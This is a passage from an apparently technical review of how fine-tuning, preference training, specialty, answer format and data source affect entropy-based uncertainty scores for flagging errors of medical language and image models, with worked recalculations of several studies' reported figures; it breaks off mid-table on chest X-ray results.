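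The experiments tested Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, none of them medical. The team sampled fifty answers per question at a temperature of 1 and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. A weak model can be well calibrated if its confidence is low, and the models' calibration error did not depend on their accuracy, whereas AUROC in the medical exams was linked to accuracy.

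Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To find the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version after supervised instruction tuning, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised tuning, which still uses cross-entropy loss, largely preserved calibration. The DPO version was much worse calibrated, and DPO does not use that loss. The comparison covers only one model lineage, but its results agree with the theory.

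Chain-of-thought reasoning left even base models poorly calibrated in mathematics, this time because they were underconfident. The most common answer to a school mathematics problem was almost always right, but the model's reasoning often led to other answers, so the most common answer's share of the responses was much lower than its accuracy. An entropy monitor would therefore withhold many correct answers. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on competition-level ones, so no single adjustment would have corrected both.

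Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. They trained small LoRA adapters, which add matrices to a model and leave its original weights fixed, to predict the distribution of a Qwen2.5 base model's answers without working through the problem. Models were better calibrated when the adapters could predict their answers well. The test doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could run it on unlabelled clinical questions. But the theory covers only questions similar to the training text and models trained with cross-entropy, and most chat models don't meet the second condition because of later training stages.

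### Preferences and rewards

Rewarding correct answers leads to different probabilities than training with cross-entropy loss. Suppose the earlier questions, where the favoured answer is right 60% of the time, have only one alternative answer. A model that gives the favoured answer with probability p earns an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is therefore to give the favoured answer every time, with zero entropy, and be wrong in 40% of cases. With cross-entropy loss, p would have settled at 0.6.

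DPO can have a similar effect without an explicit reward. For a preferred and a rejected answer, it minimises:

Loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before DPO, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and 60% of the people judging them prefer the first. At the minimum of the loss, the model's odds equal the starting odds of 1.5 times 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the probability of the favoured answer rises to 98.9%, and the entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.06 nats. Real training usually stops before it reaches the minimum, but it moves the probabilities in this direction.

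Reinforcement learning does not lower entropy at every step. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the change that follows when an update raises the logit of one token k by a small amount ε:

ΔH ≈ −ε pₖ (H + ln pₖ).

Rewarding a token lowers the entropy H if the token's probability pₖ is above e^(−H), and raises it if pₖ is below that level. Penalizing the token has the opposite effect.

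They then extend the result to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method that samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. A GRPO update moves the logits of all the tokens, so the formula gains a baseline:

ΔH ≈ −α (Sₖ − Σ pᵢSᵢ), where Sᵢ = pᵢ(H + ln pᵢ).

The step size α is positive for answers that score above the group average and negative for the others. The next table applies both formulas to a model that chooses among three tokens. The entropy is 0.80 nats, so the dividing level in the simpler formula is 0.45.

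| Probability of the rewarded token | Entropy change, one logit raised by 0.1 | Entropy change, GRPO step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.031 | −0.014 |
| 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| 0.1 | +0.015 | +0.032 |

If every sampled token earned the same reward, the GRPO changes would cancel out on average, because the model picks the first token 70% of the time. Entropy falls when rewards go mostly to tokens that were already likely. Wang and colleagues use this effect to explain entropy collapse, the rapid loss of variety that developers often see when training keeps rewarding safe, high-probability responses. Most algorithms apply the same reward or penalty to every token in a response, including tokens that had little effect on its quality.

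The formulas suggest that this training could help a monitor at first. When the model's most probable answer is wrong, penalising it and rewarding the right one both raise the entropy, while training lowers the entropy on questions where the most probable answer is already right. But once the right answers become the most probable on the questions the model had wrong, further rewards lower the entropy on those questions too. On a new clinical question, no reward or penalty corrects a wrong answer, and a model trained to concentrate its probability may concentrate it on that answer. That would fit the overconfidence Nakkiran and colleagues found, although neither study tested this explanation.

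Developers can also counteract the collapse by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model or a bonus for high entropy to the training objective. Both additions are common, but the derivation leaves them out. Wang and colleagues propose ignoring updates from tokens with an unusually large effect on entropy, and report that this keeps entropy more stable. Two versions of a model could therefore have similar accuracy but different entropies because of a training setting that the hospital never sees.

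### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA limits the change to a weight matrix W to the product of two narrow matrices:

ΔW = (α / r) · BA, where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant.

A low rank limits how closely training can fit individual examples. Both methods can minimise the same cross-entropy loss, but the one that fits its training labels more closely will usually assign them probabilities nearer to 1 and so have lower entropy on those examples.

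*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) compared the two methods on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter text classifier. The task, from the SNLI dataset, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The experiment used one small model, one random seed and no clinical data, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a medical language model.

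| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Mean confidence in the top answer | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| ECE | 0.018 | 0.149 | 0.152 |
| Accuracy on validation examples | 66.7% | 60.7% | 54.1% |

The entropy gap is large for a task with three answers, where the maximum entropy is 1.10 nats. A cut-off of 0.3 nats chosen for the fully tuned model would probably flag far more answers from either LoRA version.

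The calibration figures that seem to favour full fine-tuning cannot apply to new examples. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so at 96% confidence and 66.7% accuracy, the fully tuned model would have an ECE of at least 0.29 on the validation set, not 0.018. The published values apparently come from training examples, where a low ECE may only mean that the model memorised the labels. If the three versions were equally confident on the validation examples, full fine-tuning would have the largest gap, at 0.29, compared with 0.22 for rank 4 and 0.19 for rank 16.

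Part of the entropy difference may also come from incomplete training. Steele used the same learning rate for every version to isolate the effect of rank, and the LoRA versions learned the task less well. A learning rate tuned for LoRA might have brought their entropy closer to the fully tuned model's.

Steele's finding about ambiguous examples has more support. About 1,500 sentence pairs each had labels from 100 people, so he could separate the pairs people agreed on from the contested ones. Under LoRA, the loss on contested pairs rose during training in all six models he tried, including two small Qwen2.5 language models. Under full fine-tuning, which he tried on four of the six, it fell. In the RoBERTa run with rank 4, the ECE was 0.289 on contested pairs and 0.055 on pairs with strong agreement. If a clinical LoRA adapter behaved the same way, its confidence would be least reliable in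 cases where clinicians disagree, and an ECE averaged over all cases would hide much of the problem.

### Continued medical training

Fine-tuning a model on medical text can make its answers less consistent. In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) started with Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model that had already been through preference training. They used LoRA to train it on 54 million tokens from Persian medical magazines and then on 20,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. They tested the original model and the fine-tuned one, Gaokerena-V, on the 168 four-option questions of an Iranian medical exam, asking each question five times with chain-of-thought prompts. They included Google's Med-Gemma for comparison.

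| | Aya-Expanse-8B | Gaokerena-V | Med-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 34.52% | 38.69% | 37.50% |
| Questions with the same option in all five runs | 44 | 10 | 168 |
| Questions with all four options chosen at least once | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Reported entropy | 1.21 | 1.62 | 0 |

Medical training raised accuracy by 4.17 percentage points, or seven questions, while entropy rose from 1.21 to 1.62. Ghassabi and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model more knowledge but made it less stable.

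The reported entropy values are doubtful because both are higher than the counts in the table allow. Five runs that cover all four options have an entropy of 1.92 bits, and five runs that don't have at most 1.52 bits, from a split of two, two and one. With the table's counts, the average per question therefore can't exceed 1.14 bits for Aya-Expanse or 1.46 bits for Gaokerena-V, and the limits are lower in nats. The paper gives neither the base of the logarithm nor the method of averaging over questions. One possible reason for the high values is that the software counted unreadable replies as an extra option. The direction of the change is still credible, because the drop from 44 unanimous questions to 10 doesn't depend on the formula, but nobody could reuse these entropies as thresholds.

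Med-Gemma scored zero because it chose the same option in all five runs of every question. It was still wrong on 105 of the 168 questions, and a monitor based on these runs would have released every one of those errors. The paper doesn't give the decoding settings for Med-Gemma. If the software always took the most probable token, the five runs would be copies of one run, and any model would score zero. That seems more likely than 840 independently sampled chains of reasoning with no change of option on any question. The zero therefore reveals nothing about how uncertain Med-Gemma was, and since the model comes from another family, it is no test of medical fine-tuning either. (Some of the chest X-ray studies tested fine-tuned adapters for MedGemma.)

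The accuracy gain appears to come from a different kind of prompt than the entropies, which were produced with chain-of-thought. The table's accuracies for Aya-Expanse and Gaokerena-V match those the paper reports elsewhere for direct prompts, which ask for an answer without reasoning. An earlier paper from the same group, *Enhancing Reasoning Skills in Small Persian Medical Language Models* (Ghassabi, Hakim and colleagues, 2025), gives chain-of-thought results for both models on the same exam. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 1.0, and an option was accepted only if at least three runs chose it. Gaokerena-V got 29.76% of the questions right and Aya-Expanse got 35.71%, so the medically trained model did worse with chain-of-thought.

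The three-out-of-five rule works like a simple monitor because it withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much. The earlier paper reports one score without penalties and another that deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so we can calculate how many questions each model left unanswered. The same calculation works for Gaokerena-R, a version of Aya-Expanse that the group trained with DPO on about 11,000 pairs of medical reasoning.

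| | Aya-Expanse-8B | Gaokerena-V | Gaokerena-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (coverage) | 140 (83%) | 120 (71%) | 136 (81%) |
| Correct among those answered | 60 (43%) | 50 (42%) | 65 (48%) |

Gaokerena-V was about as accurate as the original model on the questions it answered, but it answered 20 fewer. A hospital that kept the rule after this medical training would have sent many more questions to its staff without getting safer answers. DPO left coverage almost unchanged. It also seems to have raised accuracy on the answered questions by five points, though a difference that size could be due to chance in samples this small. All three models would be far too inaccurate for clinical use.

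Ghassabi and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from Aya-Expanse's training, which mixed synthetic data from several teacher models. But Aya-Expanse itself had the same training and was steadier. Another possible explanation is the prompt. Gaokerena-V's medical training data contained articles and doctors' replies rather than worked reasoning, so a request to reason step by step may have been unlike anything in that data. On a translated set of about 1,000 medical questions, Gaokerena-V scored 2.7 points higher than Aya-Expanse with direct prompts but 6.7 points lower with chain-of-thought. Gaokerena-R, which was trained on worked reasoning, led with chain-of-thought.

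### Token entropy and diversity of meaning

Fine-tuning can change how much of a model's token entropy comes from wording and how much from content. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and fine-tuned models on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and story writing, but not on clinical tasks. They calculated an entropy rate by dividing the entropy of an answer's content by the number of tokens in the answer. Fine-tuning generally lowered the entropy, though how much depended heavily on the task. But the correlation between the entropy rate and the diversity of meaning nearly tripled after they adjusted for model family, task, prompt and answer length.

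Most of a base model's uncertainty may be about how to phrase an answer, and fine-tuning may increase the share that is about what the answer is. If so, average token entropy would be a better substitute for semantic entropy after fine-tuning than before, and it requires generating only one answer instead of ten. It would still miss errors that the model repeats every time.

Answer length complicates any comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Cheng and colleagues split the total entropy of a response into two parts:

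H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X).

Here X is the prompt, N is the length of the response and Y is its text. The first part is uncertainty about when the model will stop, and the second is uncertainty about what it will write. In base models, longer responses to a prompt often had less entropy per token. Fine-tuning mostly shifted this relation in the positive direction, so entropy per token fell less with length or even rose.

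Fine-tuning can make summed token entropy, the safest score in the general-domain comparison of model families, more sensitive to answer length. As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model can answer a question in 50 tokens at 0.8 nats each or in 200 tokens at 0.5 nats each, for sums of 40 and 100 nats. A tuned version might have 0.3 and 0.4 nats per token at the same lengths, for sums of 15 and 80. Its entropy per token is lower in both cases, but the long answer now scores more than five times as high as the short one, up from two and a half times. A monitor using this score on the tuned model would be more likely to flag an answer just because it is long.

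### What to retest after a fine-tune

A monitor needs retesting after every fine-tune, and the threshold is the easiest part to check. A hospital can run the new version on recent cases and compare the share the monitor flags with the share it flagged before the update. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it would have revealed the Persian model's drop in coverage from 83% to 71%. A stable share is not enough to clear the new version, because errors among the released answers may still have increased.

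When a model has been fine-tuned on preferences or rewards, a hospital should assume that the old relation between entropy and error no longer holds. There is more reason to expect the relation to survive supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from general questions and a single comparison of Mistral models. Checking whether entropy is still calibrated requires cases with known answers.

None of the five research groups reports an AUROC for the same model before and after fine-tuning, so whether the ranking transfers is unknown. If fine-tuning sharpens the probabilities uniformly, the ranking could stay nearly the same, as with the doubled logits in the yes-or-no example. But fine-tuning also changes which questions the model gets wrong, and that can change the AUROC. The cases labelled for the calibration check can also be used to measure AUROC, without further labelling. They should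 be run with the prompt that clinicians will use, since switching from direct answers to chain-of-thought reversed which of Aya-Expanse and Gaokerena-V was more accurate.

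## How much does the signal vary between specialties, tasks and hospitals?

Entropy's ability to find errors can vary as much between specialties as between models. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested thirteen language models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy detected GPT-4.1's errors with an AUROC of 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.50, no better than chance, in speech-language pathology.

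A gap like this can have several causes. One specialty's questions may be harder, so the model gets more of them wrong. The answers may take a different form, such as a paragraph instead of a multiple-choice letter. Or the data may come from a different source, such as another hospital. Most studies change more than one of these at once, so they can rarely show why AUROC is low in a new department.

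### Eleven specialties

The four-option questions come from two collections. S-MedQA, which combines two sets of medical exam questions, supplied 145 from each of six common specialties. MedExQA, a set of practice tests from the web, supplied between 106 and 372 from each of five less common ones. Ten of the 13 models are open: six general-purpose models from the Llama and Mistral families, two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B) and two biomedical models. The other three are from OpenAI. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.6, with the options reordered each time, and semantic entropy was calculated over the options it chose.

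The paper lists AUROC by specialty only for the OpenAI models. The first six rows are from S-MedQA and the rest from MedExQA.

| Specialty | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 89% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gastroenterology | 90% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Infectious diseases | 89% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Neurology | 88% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
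| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 90% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Paediatrics | 90% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Biomedical engineering | 89% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Occupational therapy | 89% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. In a typical common specialty, GPT-4.1 got only about 15 of the 145 questions wrong. With so few errors, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 is roughly ±0.15, so the gap between cardiology and gastroenterology may not be real. The evidence for a real difference is better in clinical psychology, which had the highest AUROC in all three models, although the models answered the same 106 questions and may have shared some of their errors.

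Difficulty explains part of the variation between specialties. Across the ten specialties other than speech-language pathology, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.76 in GPT-4o-mini and 0.68 in GPT-4.1-mini (calculated from the published figures). The correlation is only 0.24 in GPT-4.1, whose accuracy hardly varies between these specialties.

The easier specialties mostly come from MedExQA, so difficulty and data source change together. Mistral-7B answered 40% to 53% of questions correctly in the six common specialties and 70% to 79% in four of the less common ones. That gap probably reflects differences between the two collections more than differences between the subjects. Comparing specialties within one collection is fairer, and there GPT-4o-mini's AUROC still ranges from 0.65 in obstetrics to 0.81 in paediatrics.

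Calibration also varied by specialty. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the lowest calibration error in about half of the specialties. In paediatrics it was the most accurate model, at 89%, but its confidence was less reliable than that of Llama-3.1-70B, which was 85% accurate. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, did well in biomedical engineering and poorly in cardiology and infectious diseases. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers instead of a score, missed its 90% target in all six common specialties with Llama-3.1-70B.

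### A small model that ranks its errors well

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC of the open models, and its lead over the second-best, s1.1-32B, was statistically significant. Llama-3.2-3B was also among the worst calibrated. When Testoni and Calixto repeated the test at a temperature of 1.0, DeepSeek-R1-70B had a higher AUROC than Llama-3.2-3B.

| Model, at a temperature of 1.0 | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
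|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 77% | 0.90 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 0.87 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.87 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77% | 0.86 | 0.036 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 70% | 0.86 | 0.093 |
| s1.1-32B | 84% | 0.85 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 0.81 | 0.048 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 67% | 0.78 | 0.030 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60% | 0.71 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 0.67 | 0.078 |

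Bentegeac and colleagues' exam results suggest that more accurate models have higher AUROCs, but Llama-3.2-3B is an exception. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.87 across the other nine models and falls to 0.53 when Llama-3.2-3B is included. If a model either knew the answer or guessed among four options, lucky guesses would limit its AUROC to about 0.77 at Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy of 42%. Llama-3.2-3B scored higher, so its entropy probably also reflects partial knowledge, such as when it can rule out two of the options.

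Shuffling the options may help too. A weak model that favours a particular letter will choose a different answer each time the order changes, which raises its entropy on questions it can't answer. But shuffling can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B had similar accuracy and a much lower AUROC.

The small model can be unsafe even though its score ranks answers well. Its AUROC is almost the same as that of Llama-3.1-70B, but its rate of undetected errors, averaged over all thresholds with Traub and colleagues' formula, is 0.199, compared with 0.045 for the larger model. Because the small model is also poorly calibrated, a hospital could sort its answers by how doubtful they are but could not read an error rate from the score. Recalibration on labelled cases might fix that, though Testoni and Calixto did not try it.

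Temperature affected DeepSeek-R1-70B more than the other models. Its overall accuracy fell from about 83% at the original settings (calculated from its results by specialty) to 77% at a temperature of 1.0, and its calibration worsened. A hospital that raises the temperature to get more varied samples may therefore be monitoring a less accurate version of the model than the one clinicians use.

### Speech-language pathology and the answer key

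All ten open models scored between 27% and 35% in speech-language pathology, where random guessing would score 25%. Model size made little difference, with Llama-3.1-70B beating Llama-3.2-3B by only 6 percentage points, compared with 16 to 34 in every other specialty. Testoni and Calixto point out that the MedExQA paper also reported near-chance scores in this specialty.

The questions may be very hard for language models. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and the paper reports no check of the key. If a model answered 90% of the questions correctly and its entropy ranked its true errors with an AUROC of 0.85, a key that was wrong on 68% of the questions would lower its measured accuracy to 31% and its measured AUROC to 0.51. Most of the answers marked wrong would be correct answers with low entropy, so entropy would barely separate them from the answers marked right.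 The three OpenAI models had measured accuracies of 31% and AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54.

These figures are equally consistent with guessing and with a wrong answer key, but the individual answers could help distinguish the two. If the models were guessing, their repeated answers would scatter and the entropy would be high. If the key were wrong, each model would tend to repeat the same answer, and different models would often agree on the same option that the key marks wrong. Specialists could also re-mark a sample of the 130 questions.

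We can't answer this question from the published calibration figures. For the OpenAI models, the paper reports the average of the ECE and the Brier score, which is between 0.013 and 0.022 in this specialty. But a model that is right 31% of the time, and whose uncertainty scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, should have a Brier score of at least about 0.21, which would put the average above 0.10. These figures must therefore be wrong, and the same models' figures in other specialties are doubtful too.

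Speech-language pathology also affects the overall results, because it makes up 7% of the questions but accounts for about 24% of Llama-3.1-70B's errors. If the answer key is wrong, the overall AUROCs understate how well entropy detects real errors.

### Question type and difficulty

Testoni and Calixto also used Llama-3.1-70B to sort the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures and other. Its labels matched a researcher's on 94 of 100 questions. Excluding Mixtral, the five largest open Llama-based and reasoning models got 84% to 87% of the definition questions right, but 62% to 72% of the procedure questions.

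Entropy separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder question types. Of the seven models compared, OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on procedural questions, at 72%, but had the worst AUROC and calibration on them. A hospital that chose a model for these questions by accuracy alone would have picked the one with the worst monitor. Llama-3.2-3B had the best AUROC on all six question types.

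The radiology study by Wienholt and colleagues allows a similar comparison with exact counts. GPT-4o answered questions on all four topics of VQA-Med 2019 under the same 0.3 cut-off, so the results nearly isolate the effect of difficulty and base rates. The counts below are calculated from the accuracies and numbers of released answers in the paper.

| Topic of the question | Right answers released | Wrong answers released |
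|---|---|---|
| Imaging technique | 96 of 102 (94%) | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Imaging plane | 83 of 89 (93%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Organ | 58 of 87 (67%) | 17 of 38 (45%) |
| Abnormality | 4 of 17 (24%) | 7 of 108 (6%) |
| All topics | 241 of 295 (82%) | 64 of 205 (31%) |

Over the whole collection, the filter released 82% of the right answers and 31% of the wrong ones, a gap of 51 percentage points. Within each topic, the gap was only 16 to 32 points. As in the earlier example of two pooled clinics, much of the overall gap came from separating hard topics from easy ones, which a radiologist can already do.

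GPT-4.1 did even worse on abnormalities. The filter released 3 of its 16 right answers (19%) and 28 of its 109 wrong ones (26%). Its accuracy fell from 12.8% without the filter to 9.7% with it, but there are too few answers to show that the filter was harmful.

Wienholt and colleagues also tested the filter on 206 images from routine examinations: 60 CT scans, 60 MRI scans, 60 radiographs and 26 angiograms. The task was to diagnose each case, and four radiologists had confirmed the reference diagnoses.

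| Collection and model | Accuracy without the filter | Questions withheld at 0.3 | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 39% | 79.0% |
| VQA-Med, GPT-4.1 | 63.2% | 25% | 76.1% |
| Routine cases, GPT-4o | 34.0% | 86% | 48.3% |
| Routine cases, GPT-4.1 | 34.5% | 39% | 45.2% |

At the same cut-off, GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions in VQA-Med and 14% in the other collection, and the error rate among released answers rose from 21% to 52%. The cut-off therefore did not transfer between the collections. However, GPT-4o also answered only 9% of VQA-Med's abnormality questions, which are the closest in kind to a diagnosis, so the type of question, rather than the change of source, could explain most of its fall in coverage.

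The filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the routine cases by 14.3 points, but only 29 answers passed it, so the gain was not statistically significant. On CT scans, only five answers passed, and one was correct. Results on complete scans could be worse, since the researchers had selected the most informative slice for the model.

### Answer format

The best entropy score depends partly on whether the model answers with a letter or in sentences. In Fazla and colleagues' medical image benchmark, the probability of the chosen letter usually beat semantic entropy. Testoni and Calixto let the models answer in sentences and scored all the tokens in the answer. On the six common specialties, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 in DeepSeek-R1-70B, compared with 0.66 and 0.69 for the two scores based on token probabilities. In s1.1-32B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 and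 0.77 for the other two.

The two benchmarks also differ in their models and subject matter, so format may not explain the whole reversal. Bentegeac and colleagues' exam results are a cleaner comparison because both measures came from the same replies, and the one based only on the answer letter beat perplexity over the whole reply.

Reasoning models write much longer responses, and Testoni and Calixto tested whether this text could be used to estimate uncertainty. They counted the tokens in the reasoning, the questions the model wrote to itself and the uses of "Wait". A regression on these counts, fitted on 40% of the questions, predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B. It ranked errors less well than semantic entropy but was better calibrated, and it needed only one response instead of ten.

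But the fitted weights differed between the two models. "Wait" counted as a sign of error in DeepSeek-R1-70B and as a sign of correctness in s1.1-32B, so a regression fitted on one model would use that signal in the wrong direction on the other. On the less common specialties, the method still worked well for DeepSeek-R1-70B but offered little improvement for s1.1-32B.

### Short answers in obstetrics

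GPT-4o gave ten free-text answers to each of 1,670 questions from the UK membership exams for specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology. Researchers had removed another 98 questions that did not suit a short answer and 56 that needed an image or table. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, and outperformed it across question types, parts of the exam and answer lengths.

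Specialists judged the answers to 105 of the questions. On this subset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.00), while perplexity had 0.57. The 0.97 may be closer to the truth than the full-set result if the grading of the full set contained many mistakes. If half of the answers were right, random grading mistakes on about 22% of all answers would lower an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.76. But the 105 questions may also have been easier to separate than the rest, and 0.97 is too high to rely on for planning until another group of specialists has repeated the result on more cases.

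Grouping answers by meaning succeeded for only 30% of the questions. Semantic entropy was still informative when grouping was incomplete, which suggests that some of its success came from variation in wording. It could therefore perform differently with a later model that phrased its answers more uniformly. The discrete version performed about as well as the standard one without needing token probabilities, which is encouraging for hospitals using closed models.

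### Unsupported facts in clinical summaries

A discharge summary may be mostly accurate and still contain one invented drug or date. To help a clinician, a monitor has to find that detail, which a single score for the whole document can't do. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) tested several entropy scores on this task as baselines for their own trained monitor. They used 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by a language model, all based on hospital notes from the same medical centre. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the notes did not support.

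The models under test read these summaries but did not write them, and the software recorded the entropy of each model's next-token distribution at every position. For semantic entropy, the model explained each sentence ten times and the software measured how much the explanations differed in meaning. Both scores therefore measure a model's uncertainty about someone else's text, which may differ from its uncertainty about its own.

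Xiao and colleagues scored each token separately and reported AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that an unsupported token gets a higher score than a supported one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average share of flagged tokens that are unsupported. Its chance level equals the share of all tokens that are unsupported, which is 0.073 in the doctors' summaries and 0.021 in the model's.

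| AUROC, with AUPRC in brackets | BioMistral-7B | OpenBioLLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' summaries, token entropy | 0.43 (0.066) | 0.48 (0.077) |
| Doctors' summaries, semantic entropy | 0.64 (0.087) | 0.58 (0.085) |
| Model's summaries, token entropy | 0.44 (0.037) | 0.54 (0.044) |
| Model's summaries, semantic entropy | 0.54 (0.105) | 0.55 (0.074) |

Token entropy was close to useless. Three of its four AUROCs are below 0.5, so supported words often looked more uncertain than unsupported ones. This is plausible because token entropy measures how predictable the next word is. Advice to continue taking metoprolol at home reads naturally whether or not the patient's notes mention the drug, while a doctor's accurate but unusual phrase may be hard for the model to predict.

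Semantic entropy did somewhat better. On BioMistral-7B's summaries, its AUPRC was about five times chance, although its AUROC was only 0.54. It probably ranked a few unsupported tokens near the top and missed most of the others. Even so, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

For the other four models (Mistral-7B, OpenBioLLM-70B and two sizes of Llama 3.1), the paper reports only the AUPRC of the best of eight baselines. This ranges from 0.09 to 0.12 on the doctors' summaries and from 0.14 to 0.21 on the model's summaries, so neither entropy score did better than that. Sliding-window entropy, which pools neighbouring tokens, was the best baseline on the doctors' summaries for four of the six models.

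These results can't be compared directly with the exam AUROCs because the summary task differs in format, share of errors and author of the text. But they do show that a monitor validated on short answers needs a new test before a hospital uses it to check documents.

### A change in how the images were made

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the task and answer format fixed while changing the images. It used image classifiers, not language models. Five ResNet-50 networks each estimated the probability that an endoscopy image of the digestive tract showed disease. The software averaged the five probabilities, calculated the predictive entropy of the average and withheld the most uncertain images.

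In the first test, the team split 6,746 images at random into training and test sets. In the second, it trained the networks on the 837 images with the most common resolution and tested them on the 5,909 images with other resolutions.

| | Random split | Different resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting disease | 0.994 | 0.723 |
| Accuracy on all test images | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Share of diseased images detected | 94.5% | 41.7% |

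The AUROC in this table measures how well the networks separate diseased from normal images, not how well entropy identifies their errors. For error detection, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between entropy and error after the change in resolution, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.65, so entropy still carried some information about which predictions were wrong.

Withholding the most uncertain 75% of the images raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%, but the remaining predictions were still less accurate than the full set of predictions in the random split. A hospital that used the monitor to send three-quarters of its cases to clinicians could still have a higher error rate among the rest than it expected from the original test.

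Calibration was easier to restore. After the change, temperature scaling with labelled images from the new group reduced the ECE from 0.172 to 0.036. Temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of errors when there are only two possible answers, so the ranking stayed the same.

The change in resolution is an imperfect proxy for a change in equipment or hospital. Images with different resolutions may also show different organs, diseases or devices. The second test had far fewer training images than the first, which would lower accuracy even if the source stayed the same. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the test can't replace validation at several centres.

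They also applied the method to images of the larynx from 210 patients and found that withholding uncertain cases improved reliability there too. Because they trained new networks for the larynx, this is evidence that the method works on a second organ after refitting. It doesn't show that a monitor fitted on one organ works on the other.

None of these studies changes only the hospital. Both sets of clinical summaries come from one medical centre, and the two radiology collections differ in their questions as well as their source. Chest X-ray studies that move from the American MIMIC-CXR dataset to the Spanish PadChest do change the hospital, but they also change the model and its fine-tuning.

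## What happened when model, fine-tuning and hospital all changed in chest X-ray studies?

Entropy identified unstable answers about equally well in two chest X-ray models from different families when they were fine-tuned on US images and tested on Spanish ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM built on Google's Gemma 3, and LLaVA-Rad-7B, a radiology VLM built on the language model Vicuna. They fine-tuned both with LoRA on questions about MIMIC-CXR images from the US, then tested them on new MIMIC-CXR questions and on PadChest images from Spain.

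The model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a finding is present. The main outcome is a flip, which occurs when the model's answer changes after the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Each PadChest question has about five rewordings, and a changed answer to any one of them counts as a flip. The uncertainty score is the predictive entropy from a single pass on the original question.

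| Fine-tuned model | AUROC for flips, MIMIC-CXR | AUROC for flips, PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.821 (196 questions) | 0.823 (861 questions) |
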